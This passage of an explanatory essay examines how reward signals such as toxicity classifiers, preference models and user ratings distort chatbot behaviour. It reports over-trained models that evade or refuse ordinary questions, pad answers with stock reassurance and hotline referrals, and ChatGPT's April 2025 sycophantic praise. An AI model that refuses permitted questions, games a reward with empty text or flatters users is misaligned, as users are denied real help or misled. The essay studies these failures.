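They repeated the experiment with a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 95%, and on negative prompts from 0% to 47%. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.5. People judged the trained model's text more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of pairs and less positive in 4%. People also found it more relevant (32% to 7%) and more fluent (36% to 10%).

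This is evidence that a sentiment reward does not always ruin the text. Two features of the set-up may have helped. The reward was a probability, which levels off. The model also only had to continue a passage, so a cheerful sentence could be a good continuation, and raters could not penalise the model for failing to answer a question.

Wu and colleagues rewarded the policy for each sentence's change in Perspective's score. For this task, they measured fluency and diversity automatically and did not ask people to judge the continuations.

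Scoring by sentence still leaves an incentive to write empty text. Suppose a text's toxicity rises from 0.10 to 0.40 after one sentence and falls to 0.15 after the next. The rewards are −0.30 and +0.25, which sum to −0.05, the starting score minus the final one. For a given starting score, the total depends only on how toxic the finished text is, so a bland text gets the same total reward as a useful one with the same final score.

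### Adding a reward for meaning

A newer approach gives the policy a second reward that empty text cannot easily earn. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained models to rewrite toxic social-media posts politely without changing what the posts say. For an original post s and a rewrite o, the reward is

R(s,o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s,o)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless. Sim is a similarity score from a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The weight λ was 5 in the final version. "Beautiful love and world peace all around" would score well on NonToxic but badly on Sim, unless the original post was about a similar subject.

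The models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, first learned from about 2,000 examples written by people. They then trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. For each post, the model generates four rewrites. The advantage of each rewrite is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The table shows results on 671 test posts. A rewrite gets a joint score above zero only if it is both non-toxic and grammatical, and the score then depends on how much of the original post's meaning it keeps. DetoxLLM is an earlier system trained on rewrites by ChatGPT.

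| Rewrites by | Non-toxic | Meaning kept | Grammatical | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1, trained only on examples | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on fewer examples, then GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |

DetoxLLM's scores show why the second reward is useful. Its rewrites are no more toxic than any other system's and more grammatical than most, but they often change the original meaning. A developer who measured only toxicity and fluency would have picked it as the best system. GRPO reduced the Llama model's fluency somewhat, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

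Raising λ, the classifier's weight in the reward, from 1 to 5 increased the rewrites' non-toxicity score from 92.9 to 96.0 but lowered their faithfulness score from 84.5 to 82.4. At 7, the non-toxicity score fell to 95.2. Yu and colleagues suspect that the classifier in the reward misses some subtle toxicity that the separate test classifier catches. If so, a heavier weight could not help. They also report that the models handle implied insults poorly.

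The paper concludes that its method outperforms human annotators, but it includes no human evaluation of the rewrites. The human rewrites score lower mainly on similarity to the original posts. A person who rephrases a post thoughtfully will move further from its wording than a model that deletes the swear word, so the scores may favour light editing.

GRPO would also have made the classroom exercise worse. If four harmless summaries earn nearly identical rewards, GRPO divides by their small standard deviation, which turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. Yu and colleagues avoid most of this problem because every post in their training set is toxic, so the rewrites differ meaningfully.

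The method suits rewriting because the original post shows what the output should mean. A chatbot answering a question has no such text. Rewarding similarity to the question would encourage the chatbot to repeat it, so the user with the cancelled flight might receive a polite restatement of the problem. Rewarding similarity to a good answer would work better, but somebody would have to write it first.

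## DeepMind's comparison of toxicity scores with human judgement

The studies in the previous section lowered toxicity scores through training, but few had people check whether the remaining high scores were accurate. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lowered a model's scores far below the best published figures and then had people read the output. They found that the scores were a fair guide to human judgement at first but became misleading once the model wrote little toxic text.

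### Selecting text by its score

The model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers detoxified it in three ways, separately and in combination. First, they dropped every training page that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages. Second, they filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. Third, they steered the model as it generated text, using a method called plug-and-play language models (PPLM). A small classifier takes the model's internal activity as input, and PPLM adjusts that activity towards text the classifier rates as harmless while staying close to the original model's predictions.

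None of the three methods is reinforcement learning, since none trains a policy on a reward, but they still test the same proxy because they all select text by a classifier's score. Like the best policy under a KL penalty, a strict filter multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on the score, which is zero for rejected text and the same constant for everything else. If the score is wrong about some kind of text, the filter and the policy will both treat that text wrongly.

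The filters also select less strongly than the reinforcement learning described earlier. Returning one of four continuations keeps the output within log 4, or about 1.4 nats, of the original model. Keeping 22% of the pages makes each remaining page about 4.5 times as common, or 1.5 nats per page. OpenAI's fiction policies moved about 10 nats from the original model in 24 tokens. Side effects that appear under such mild selection should worry a developer who trains on the score.

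The table shows the probability of toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, as measured by Perspective.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with steering (best earlier result) | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| DeepMind's model, untreated | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
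| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The best score is 17 times lower than the previous record on non-toxic prompts and 6 times lower on toxic prompts. Because the published figures are rounded, the first ratio could be anywhere from 11 to 34. If every non-toxic prompt carries equal risk, the best score of 0.01 corresponds to about one flagged continuation in 2,500, compared with one in 44 for the untreated model. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements on such low scores would mean much, because the scores came from an imperfect classifier.

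### Human ratings of the same text

For the human study, at least three people rated each of 300 samples from each version of the model. They read the prompt for context but judged only the model's continuation, so praise for a nation's folk songs counted as harmless even if the prompt had insulted the nation. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long, instead of the usual 20, because short fragments often give too little context and a cut in the middle of a word can accidentally leave a swear word.

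Detoxified models seldom produce high-scoring text, so the researchers oversampled it and corrected for this when they computed averages. Agreement among the annotators was only fair. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.49 for the untreated model. The instructions were unclear about how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults, discriminatory political opinions and some other cases.

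All the interventions lowered the average human toxicity rating, and versions of the model with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. So the Perspective score worked as a proxy, in the sense that reducing it made the model less offensive to readers.

The agreement broke down among the texts with the highest scores. People judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap widened as the researchers strengthened the intervention or combined methods. After strong intervention, most of these texts were false positives, harmless texts that the classifier rated as toxic. The evidence is thin for the combination of all three methods, because its sample contained only three texts in this range.

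The published high-scoring examples include a description of a refreshing beer, at 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons, at 0.95. Welbl and colleagues do not explain these scores, but five of their seven examples contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur, and another advertises music software named Idiot. These strings of letters probably caused Perspective's high scores.

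Both findings make sense when toxic text is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, the classifier flags 8.9% of all texts, and nine in ten of the flags are correct. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.2%, the classifier flags about 1.2% of texts, and only one flag in seven is correct. The flagged share and the true share have both fallen, so the averages still agree. But the classifier would flag 1% of texts even from a model that never wrote anything toxic, and a developer could lower that figure only by making the model avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

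Filtering also made the scores of individual texts agree less with human ratings. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly Perspective and the annotators ordered the texts, was 0.49 for the untreated model, 0.30 after the strictest data filter and 0.17 when the researchers added the output filter. Steering did not weaken the correlation, which was 0.59 with steering alone and 0.49 with all three methods. The loss of agreement therefore depends on how a developer applies the score as well as on how far the score falls.

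### Words that raise the score

Words that name a social group (identity terms) were especially common among the false positives. In the untreated model's output, 4.1% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all continuations. After the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained it. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

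The 30.2% is a share of flagged text, so it can rise because other kinds of flagged text disappear faster, even if the filtered model did not write about gay people more often. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations about gay people and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. One false positive, a garbled but affectionate anniversary greeting to a gay family, scored 0.89.

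The filtered model also became worse at predicting ordinary text about some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the loss, the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token of real text, in nats. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the untreated model had nearly the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among sentences about four American ethnic groups, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans, although before filtering it was lower for them than for European Americans (3.46 against 3.68).

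Some of the loss of ability was general. The strictest filter made the model about as good at predicting web text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Annotators still rated every version's continuations as nearly equally comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt, with ratings within four percentage points of the untreated model's, so a fluency check would have missed this loss.

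Even the loss can miss it. Suppose an output filter accepts rejected text with a small probability ε, so that it never runs forever. The probability of any document x under the filtered model is then at least ε times its original probability p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the document's length n in tokens gives

increase in loss per token ≤ ln(1/ε) / n

With ε at one in a hundred million and a document of 500 tokens, the loss increases by at most 0.04 nats per token. If a filter rejected every text that mentions female actors, the model would almost never write one, but its loss on such texts would hardly change. Welbl and colleagues therefore take a large increase as evidence of bias, but not a small one as evidence of fairness.

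### Dialect

African-American English also raises toxicity scores. Welbl and colleagues ran 10,000 tweets in that dialect and 10,000 in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, through Perspective. The classifier scored 27.9% of the African-American tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. The untreated model already predicted the African-American tweets less well, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, probably because the dialect makes up a tiny fraction of the web text it learned from. The data filter widened this gap.

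The researchers then used the tweets as prompts. After filtering, the probability of toxicity by Perspective's scores was 0.22 for African-American prompts and 0.14 for white-aligned ones. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margin of error on 100 samples each. A developer who relied on Perspective would have concluded that the model was still more toxic when it continued African-American prompts, and might have filtered further.

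At about the same time, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested dialect more closely in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They used tweets in African-American English paired with versions in white-aligned English that had the same content. They detoxified a version of GPT-2 in four ways, including steering and picking the least toxic of ten outputs, with training data from comments that Jigsaw had published.

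With steering, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on labelled comments, with an adjustable strength. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without GeDi, and nearly 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the general increase comes from testing on tweets after training on comments, but that cannot easily explain why the gap between the dialects grew with the strength of detoxification.

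They also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's own, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also reduced quality. The drop in quality was larger on African-American prompts, especially in how well the continuations stayed on topic. For example, one prompt began with the writer confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and a detoxified model continued the African-American version with a remark about somebody being from Michigan.

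Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the classifiers' training data. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often label it as toxic, and much abuse targets minorities, so the names of minority groups often appear in toxic comments. A classifier learns both patterns, and any method that relies on it passes them on. They expect the same problem when developers control sentiment, because sentiment data are often biased against some racial groups.

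### Avoiding subjects, including kind remarks about them

These results explain one way a toxicity score makes a model bland. The classifier can't reliably distinguish an attack on gay people from a friendly remark about them, so a model trained using its scores learns to avoid the subject and stops making friendly remarks as well as attacks. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

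Welbl and colleagues published a few pairs of continuations that illustrate how filtering changed the text. For the prompt "You have to really love something to", the untreated model wrote of putting up with "stupidity, ignorance, betrayal", and scored 0.86 for toxicity. The most heavily filtered model's continuation mentioned a lifetime goal and somebody's blog, and scored 0.07. When a prompt began describing the fate of "the 99%", the untreated model predicted that they would be the losers, and the filtered model said they would be able to get the Apple Watch. The untreated versions are gloomy but hardly abusive. The filtered ones resemble the company newsletter prose that Faal and colleagues obtained with reinforcement learning, though a few chosen examples cannot show how common this was.

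A chatbot trained on the score would have the same incentive in conversation. If a parent asks what to say to a son who has just come out as gay, a warm answer will probably use the word "gay". Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. The reward could therefore favour a vague answer about the importance of family, just as it favoured evasion in the earlier example about abusive relationships.

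### How newer studies measure toxicity

Researchers continued to use Perspective after the DeepMind results. In their review of 241 papers that used or studied it, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. If the same classifier both filters the training data and evaluates the model, the evaluation won't reveal the classifier's errors, because a model that has learned to avoid wrongly flagged texts will score well. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough for a 20-token continuation but covers only the opening of most chatbot answers.

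Researchers have continued to rely on Perspective since. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) used it to score continuations in 17 languages, chosen because Perspective supports them. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, used it to score GPT-2's output but listed bias against African-American English among the tool's limitations.

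Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had chat models rewrite their own toxic text and then trained them to prefer the rewrites. For one model, the share of outputs that Perspective scored above 50% fell from 33.7% to 8.0%. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate against minority groups, so many outputs probably mention the groups whose names raise the score. It is therefore important to know how many of the remaining 8% are false positives, which Perspective's scores cannot show. The researchers also use the average score of the 50 worst outputs to measure severity, but Perspective's scores do not measure severity.

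Other studies have replaced Perspective. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, reduced toxicity by damping the neurons that respond most strongly to toxic text. They scored the results with an open classifier, because Perspective is not public and might be discontinued, and added a human evaluation. They justified their choice of classifier by its high agreement with Perspective (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). This agreement makes the new figures comparable with older ones, but also suggests the two classifiers may share errors.

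The other common replacement is a language model instructed to rate the text. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration on X, switched to a language model because Perspective's scores do not measure severity. A small OpenAI model's ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, and a small Google model's had a correlation of 0.72. The study used the Google model because it was nearly ten times cheaper. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared detoxified rewrites in nine languages. Chinese was the only language in which a toxicity classifier matched human ratings better than all the language models did. The classifier did poorly in the other eight languages.

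*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most thorough comparison. Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity from 1 to 7, with an alpha of 0.68. The researchers then tested 120 judges, built from ten recent language models with different prompts and rating scales. On average, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.16 points. Perspective was 0.82 points too low, and Detoxify was 1.03 points too low.

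Part of that difference arises because Vaugrante and Hagendorff stretched the classifiers' probabilities over the 1 to 7 scale as if they measured severity. The test sentences also came from a language model instructed to write at varied levels of toxicity, whereas a detoxified model's output contains few toxic texts and many borderline ones. The result therefore does not show how well the judges would avoid false positives on such output. Individual ratings were also less accurate than the averages, and most of the toxicity judges missed the human rating of a sentence by more than half a point on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a finding that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use such a judge explicitly check it against people.

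Newer tools still have trouble with identity terms and dialect. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and they flagged too many replies that argued against hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. No model agreed reliably with annotators from those groups, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old,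 so current ones may do better.

Preference models can have a similar bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on questions and answers that software had translated into African-American English. The models' accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred fell by 4 percentage points on average, and all 17 gave higher scores to the original versions. On pairs of texts written by people, however, 11 of the 17 scored the African-American version slightly higher. The translations were only moderately natural, which may account for some of the penalty. The evidence for a bias against the dialect is therefore weaker for preference models than for toxicity classifiers.

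## Reassuring boilerplate in Anthropic's Constitutional AI

Unlike most toxicity classifiers, a preference model scores an answer together with the question, so it should be harder to satisfy with stock phrases. An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, suggests that it can still fail in a similar way. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes chatbots trained with a preference model that had learned about harmlessness from choices another AI made by following written principles. When trained for too long, the chatbots told people who asked about racism or terrorism that they were valued and cared for.

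### From written principles to a reward

The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with almost any request. They gave it about 183,000 red-team prompts, which people or a language model had written to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. They then told the assistant to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it. It did this four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They then trained a fresh language model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

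That model then wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and a principle from a second list of 16, and had to pick answer A or B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model gave to A and B became the label for that pair. Anthropic's researchers mixed these comparisons with 135,000 others in which people had picked the more helpful answer, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward. The human input on harmlessness consisted of the principles and a few worked examples.

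The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy. The researchers kept the training settings of an earlier Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 and suggested that the penalty might be unnecessary. With that β, a policy 100 nats from the reference model loses only 0.1 points of reward. If one answer scores 0.01 higher than another, the preference model expects people to prefer it 50.25% of the time, but the optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of writing it over the other by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training stops far short of that optimum, so the result depends heavily on the number of training steps.

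### An answer and its padding

Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models could be too harsh or include boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their answers to most red-team prompts. They published two examples but no counts. In one, the user asks whether white people are superior to other races, and the model answers in six sentences.

| Sentence | Content | Prompts it would fit |
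|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the idea false and harmful | This one |
| 2 | States that all humans are equal and that racism causes suffering | Most questions about racism |
| 3 | Sympathises, since "it's totally normal to wonder" | Most questions about an offensive belief |
| 4 | Repeats that people of every race have equal value | This one, but sentences 1 and 2 have covered it |
| 5 | "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." | Any |
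| 6 | Offers to listen | Any |

The first two sentences answer the question in 34 of the 98 words. The last two are so generic that they could equally follow an unrelated question, such as one about a tax return. The user gave no sign of distress, and "worthy exactly as you are" is an odd thing to tell somebody who may believe in white superiority. The answer also gives no evidence that the idea is false, which could have helped a user who was really wondering.

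The other example in *Constitutional AI* answers a question about whether terrorist attacks can be justified. Like the first, it moves from a firm no to sympathy for the question and a second no. The order differs only at the end, where the offer to listen comes before the line about being "valid, valued, and cared for". The last two sentences of each answer would also fit the other.

Bai and colleagues did not trace these phrases to particular principles, but some of the published ones are candidates. Five of the 16 principles for comparing answers have politeness, friendliness or cordiality as a criterion, and only three mention helpfulness. A kind closing line would rarely make an answer lose on politeness or friendliness and might sometimes make it win. One of the 16 principles for rewriting answers is to respond like a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist".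 With four random draws from the 16, about 23% of the prompts had at least one rewrite under this principle. The model had therefore probably learned a therapist's phrases before reinforcement learning began, and the reward only had to make them more common.

In one published chain of rewrites, padding builds up without any reward for it. The user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first rewrite advises against theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. The assistant calls this perfect in its next critique, but the procedure requires more critiques. In the third, the assistant asks for stronger discouragement, and in the fourth it raises the concern that talk of illegality is too intense for young children. The last version ends by advising the user to "Always try to act in an ethical and respectful manner towards others." The researchers also scored the rewrites with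 preference models trained on human choices, and found that harmlessness rose with each rewrite while helpfulness fell.

### Refusals and referrals to therapy

The earlier Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, had a cruder version of the problem. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful of its two answers at every turn, and the preference model learned to score the other answer higher. Many of the resulting policies gave "the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions", such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

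Models trained on these human labels also became evasive. *Constitutional AI* includes a sample in which one such model, asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, replies that it cannot respond to this content. In another, it declines to suggest a career path for a woman. The model trained with AI comparisons answers both questions, and explains the first by describing bias in arrests, charges and sentences. Toxicity classifiers push models away from the same subjects because the words used to discuss them resemble abuse. Here the preference model had the whole question as input, but the policy still learned to avoid it.

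Refusal was an easy way to score well. "I can't answer that" is hardly ever the more harmful of two answers, and a model only has to recognise a risky request to use it. The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. But crowdworkers chose the more harmful answer at each turn and the conversation continued from there, so after the first turn the data contained little that resembled a sophisticated reply. The models learned what to avoid without good examples to follow.

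The scores fitted this explanation. The policy's answers to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the preference model's training data, but its answers to ordinary requests scored well within that range. The policy had over-optimised harmlessness while it still had room to become more helpful. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

Bai and colleagues also blame the instructions to the raters. They write that the workers had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which probably favoured evasion, although a footnote and the earlier study describe the workers as choosing the more harmful one. Neither instruction discourages refusals. For the new evaluation, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This probably explains why the model trained on human harmlessness labels now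 had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the model trained only to be helpful. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the researchers suspect it was becoming more evasive. They had also hired a different group of workers, which may account for some of the difference from the earlier study.

Under the new instructions, crowdworkers rated the models trained with AI comparisons as more harmless than those trained on human labels, and the researchers found the former "virtually never evasive". Boilerplate is a milder fault than evasiveness, since a user who has to read an irrelevant compliment still gets an answer.

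### Remedies for over-training

Anthropic's researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. Three of the 16 principles used to compare responses warn against such answers, for example ones that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". None of the 16 discourages empty reassurance.

The researchers reported that drawing a principle at random for each comparison made the preference model's scores more robust than always using the same one. A quirk in the wording of one principle then affects only about a sixteenth of the labels. Random drawing would help less against a phrase that does well under most of the principles.

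The remaining remedies changed how confident the labels were. If the label gives answer a a probability q of beating answer b, training pushes the difference between their scores towards

r(a) − r(b) = log( q / (1 − q) )

A soft label is the feedback model's own probability that a response is the better one. If that probability is 0.6, the difference between the two responses' scores settles at about 0.41. A hard label is 1 for the winner, so the difference can keep growing. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

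Soft labels did not work when the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. The reasoning improved its judgement but usually ended with an explicit choice, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1. With these labels, the policy learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. By the formula above, these ranges limit the score difference for a training pair to about 1.39 and 0.41 respectively, while a label of 99% would allow 4.6. The human helpfulness labels were not clamped, so the narrow range also gave harmlessness less weight in the mixture.

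This resembles the capped rewards described earlier, but the limit applies only to the labels, so the preference model can still score a new answer higher than any answer in its training data.

The evidence that these remedies reduced boilerplate is weak. Bai and colleagues write that the strategies "qualitatively" seemed to produce more varied and better answers, meaning they read samples. They did not report how often stock phrases appeared before and after each change, although these would have been easy to count and the MIT group had counted similar phrases in its chatbots in 2019.

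Samples from a model trained with the 40% to 60% clamp still contain some reassuring boilerplate. When asked whether one can trust Asians, the model rejects the stereotype at length, suggests therapy and ends with "I'm here to support you." The same sentence begins the offer of help in its answer to a person whose husband hits them, where it at least suits the situation. Wording is therefore a poor guide to what counts as boilerplate, because that also depends on the question being answered.

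### One model at five points in training

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a single broad aim, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a detailed list of principles. They wrote nine versions of this aim and had a feedback model use them to judge 97,706 pairs of answers to questions about topics such as an AI's desire for power or survival. They trained a preference model on these comparisons alone, then used it to train a chatbot with 175 billion parameters for 500 steps. The chatbot started as a helpful assistant that had already been trained for 250 steps. The table summarises its answers to two questions during training.

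| Further steps | Would you choose immortality or limitless power? | What would you do if you were invisible for a day but trapped in a high school? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality | Would spy, steal food and play pranks |
| 100 | Chooses immortality, but adds that there is no right answer | Would observe people and avoid playing tricks |
| 250 | Declines to choose, and thanks the user for asking | Denies having desires, then discusses good and bad uses of invisibility |
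| 400 | Refers the user to family, doctors, lawyers and counsellors | Suggests talking to people who have attended high school |
| 500 | Offers counselling and mental health resources | Offers support hotlines |

By the end of training, the model was offering a hotline to someone who had asked a playful question about invisibility. Kundu and colleagues place its best performance at around step 250 and describe the model as somewhat evasive after that. The table suggests the decline began earlier for the first question, which no longer got a real answer at step 250. These are single answers to two questions the researchers picked, so they illustrate the drift but don't measure it. The researchers also noticed that the over-trained model often opened with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to".

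None of the nine principles mentions counselling. Their criteria include whether an answer shows that an AI puts humanity's good above its own interests. Referring the user to human professionals is a safe way to meet this criterion on any subject, which may be why the policy learned to do it.

Crowdworkers found this model less and less helpful as training went on. Its harmlessness rating eventually fell too, because the crowdworkers had instructions to mark down evasion. The researchers also used a language model trained to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. It scored the evasive model as the most harmless of the three compared, so a developer who watched only this score would have kept training.

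### The missing helpfulness data

Kundu and colleagues hypothesise that the model became evasive mainly because its preference model was trained without helpfulness comparisons. Half of the prompts in reinforcement learning were ordinary requests for help, and the preference model had not learned what makes a good answer to them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that preference models trained only on harmlessness comparisons did significantly worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer, which makes the hypothesis more plausible.

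The researchers also trained a second chatbot from the same starting point, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps. Its preference model had learned from 97,706 additional human comparisons about helpfulness, and this chatbot did not become evasive. Crowdworkers rated it about as helpful as a model trained with the original Constitutional AI principles and nearly as harmless. This is good evidence for the explanation, though the researchers had also converted the AI's probabilities into hard labels for the second preference model only, to match the human labels.

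Helpfulness data cannot be a complete remedy, however, because the preference model in the 2022 experiment was trained on plenty of it and the over-trained chatbots still gave boilerplate reassurance. The earlier Anthropic study suggests a possible reason. A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons may first identify the kind of prompt and then apply the matching standard. On a hostile prompt, it would reward harmlessness, with little weight on whether the answer was useful. Adding helpfulness data would stop a model from refusing ordinary requests but do less to remove the padding from its answers about racism.

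### Flattery in later Claude models

Anthropic's recent publications deal with sycophancy, which overlaps with stock reassurance. A December 2025 Anthropic post defines sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful, and describes how the company has reduced it in Claude. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users objected to Claude's view and 9% when they didn't.

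The company then trained new models on invented relationship problems, using a method much like the 2022 one. Claude wrote two answers to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, since much else changes between models. A Claude model also graded the test responses, and people checked only a small subset, so the grader could share some of the blind spots of the models it judged.

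These figures do not measure how common stock reassurance is. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The 2022 answer about white superiority rejects the idea from its first sentence and maintains that position throughout, so it would pass most of these checks despite its compliment.

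## ChatGPT's excessive praise in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise its users for almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. The reward discussed in those accounts came from users' approval rather than a toxicity or sentiment classifier, but it often led to much the same language.

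### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday the company started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

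Users had been posting examples of the praise. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication. By the user's account, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on that case. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that another user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot appeared to reassure a third user, who said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. People shared these replies because they were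 absurd, so the examples do not show how common such praise was, and OpenAI has not published a rate.

### Thumbs-up ratings as a reward

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the excessive praise to too much focus on short-term feedback, which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and described the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

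The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Another was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users had liked.

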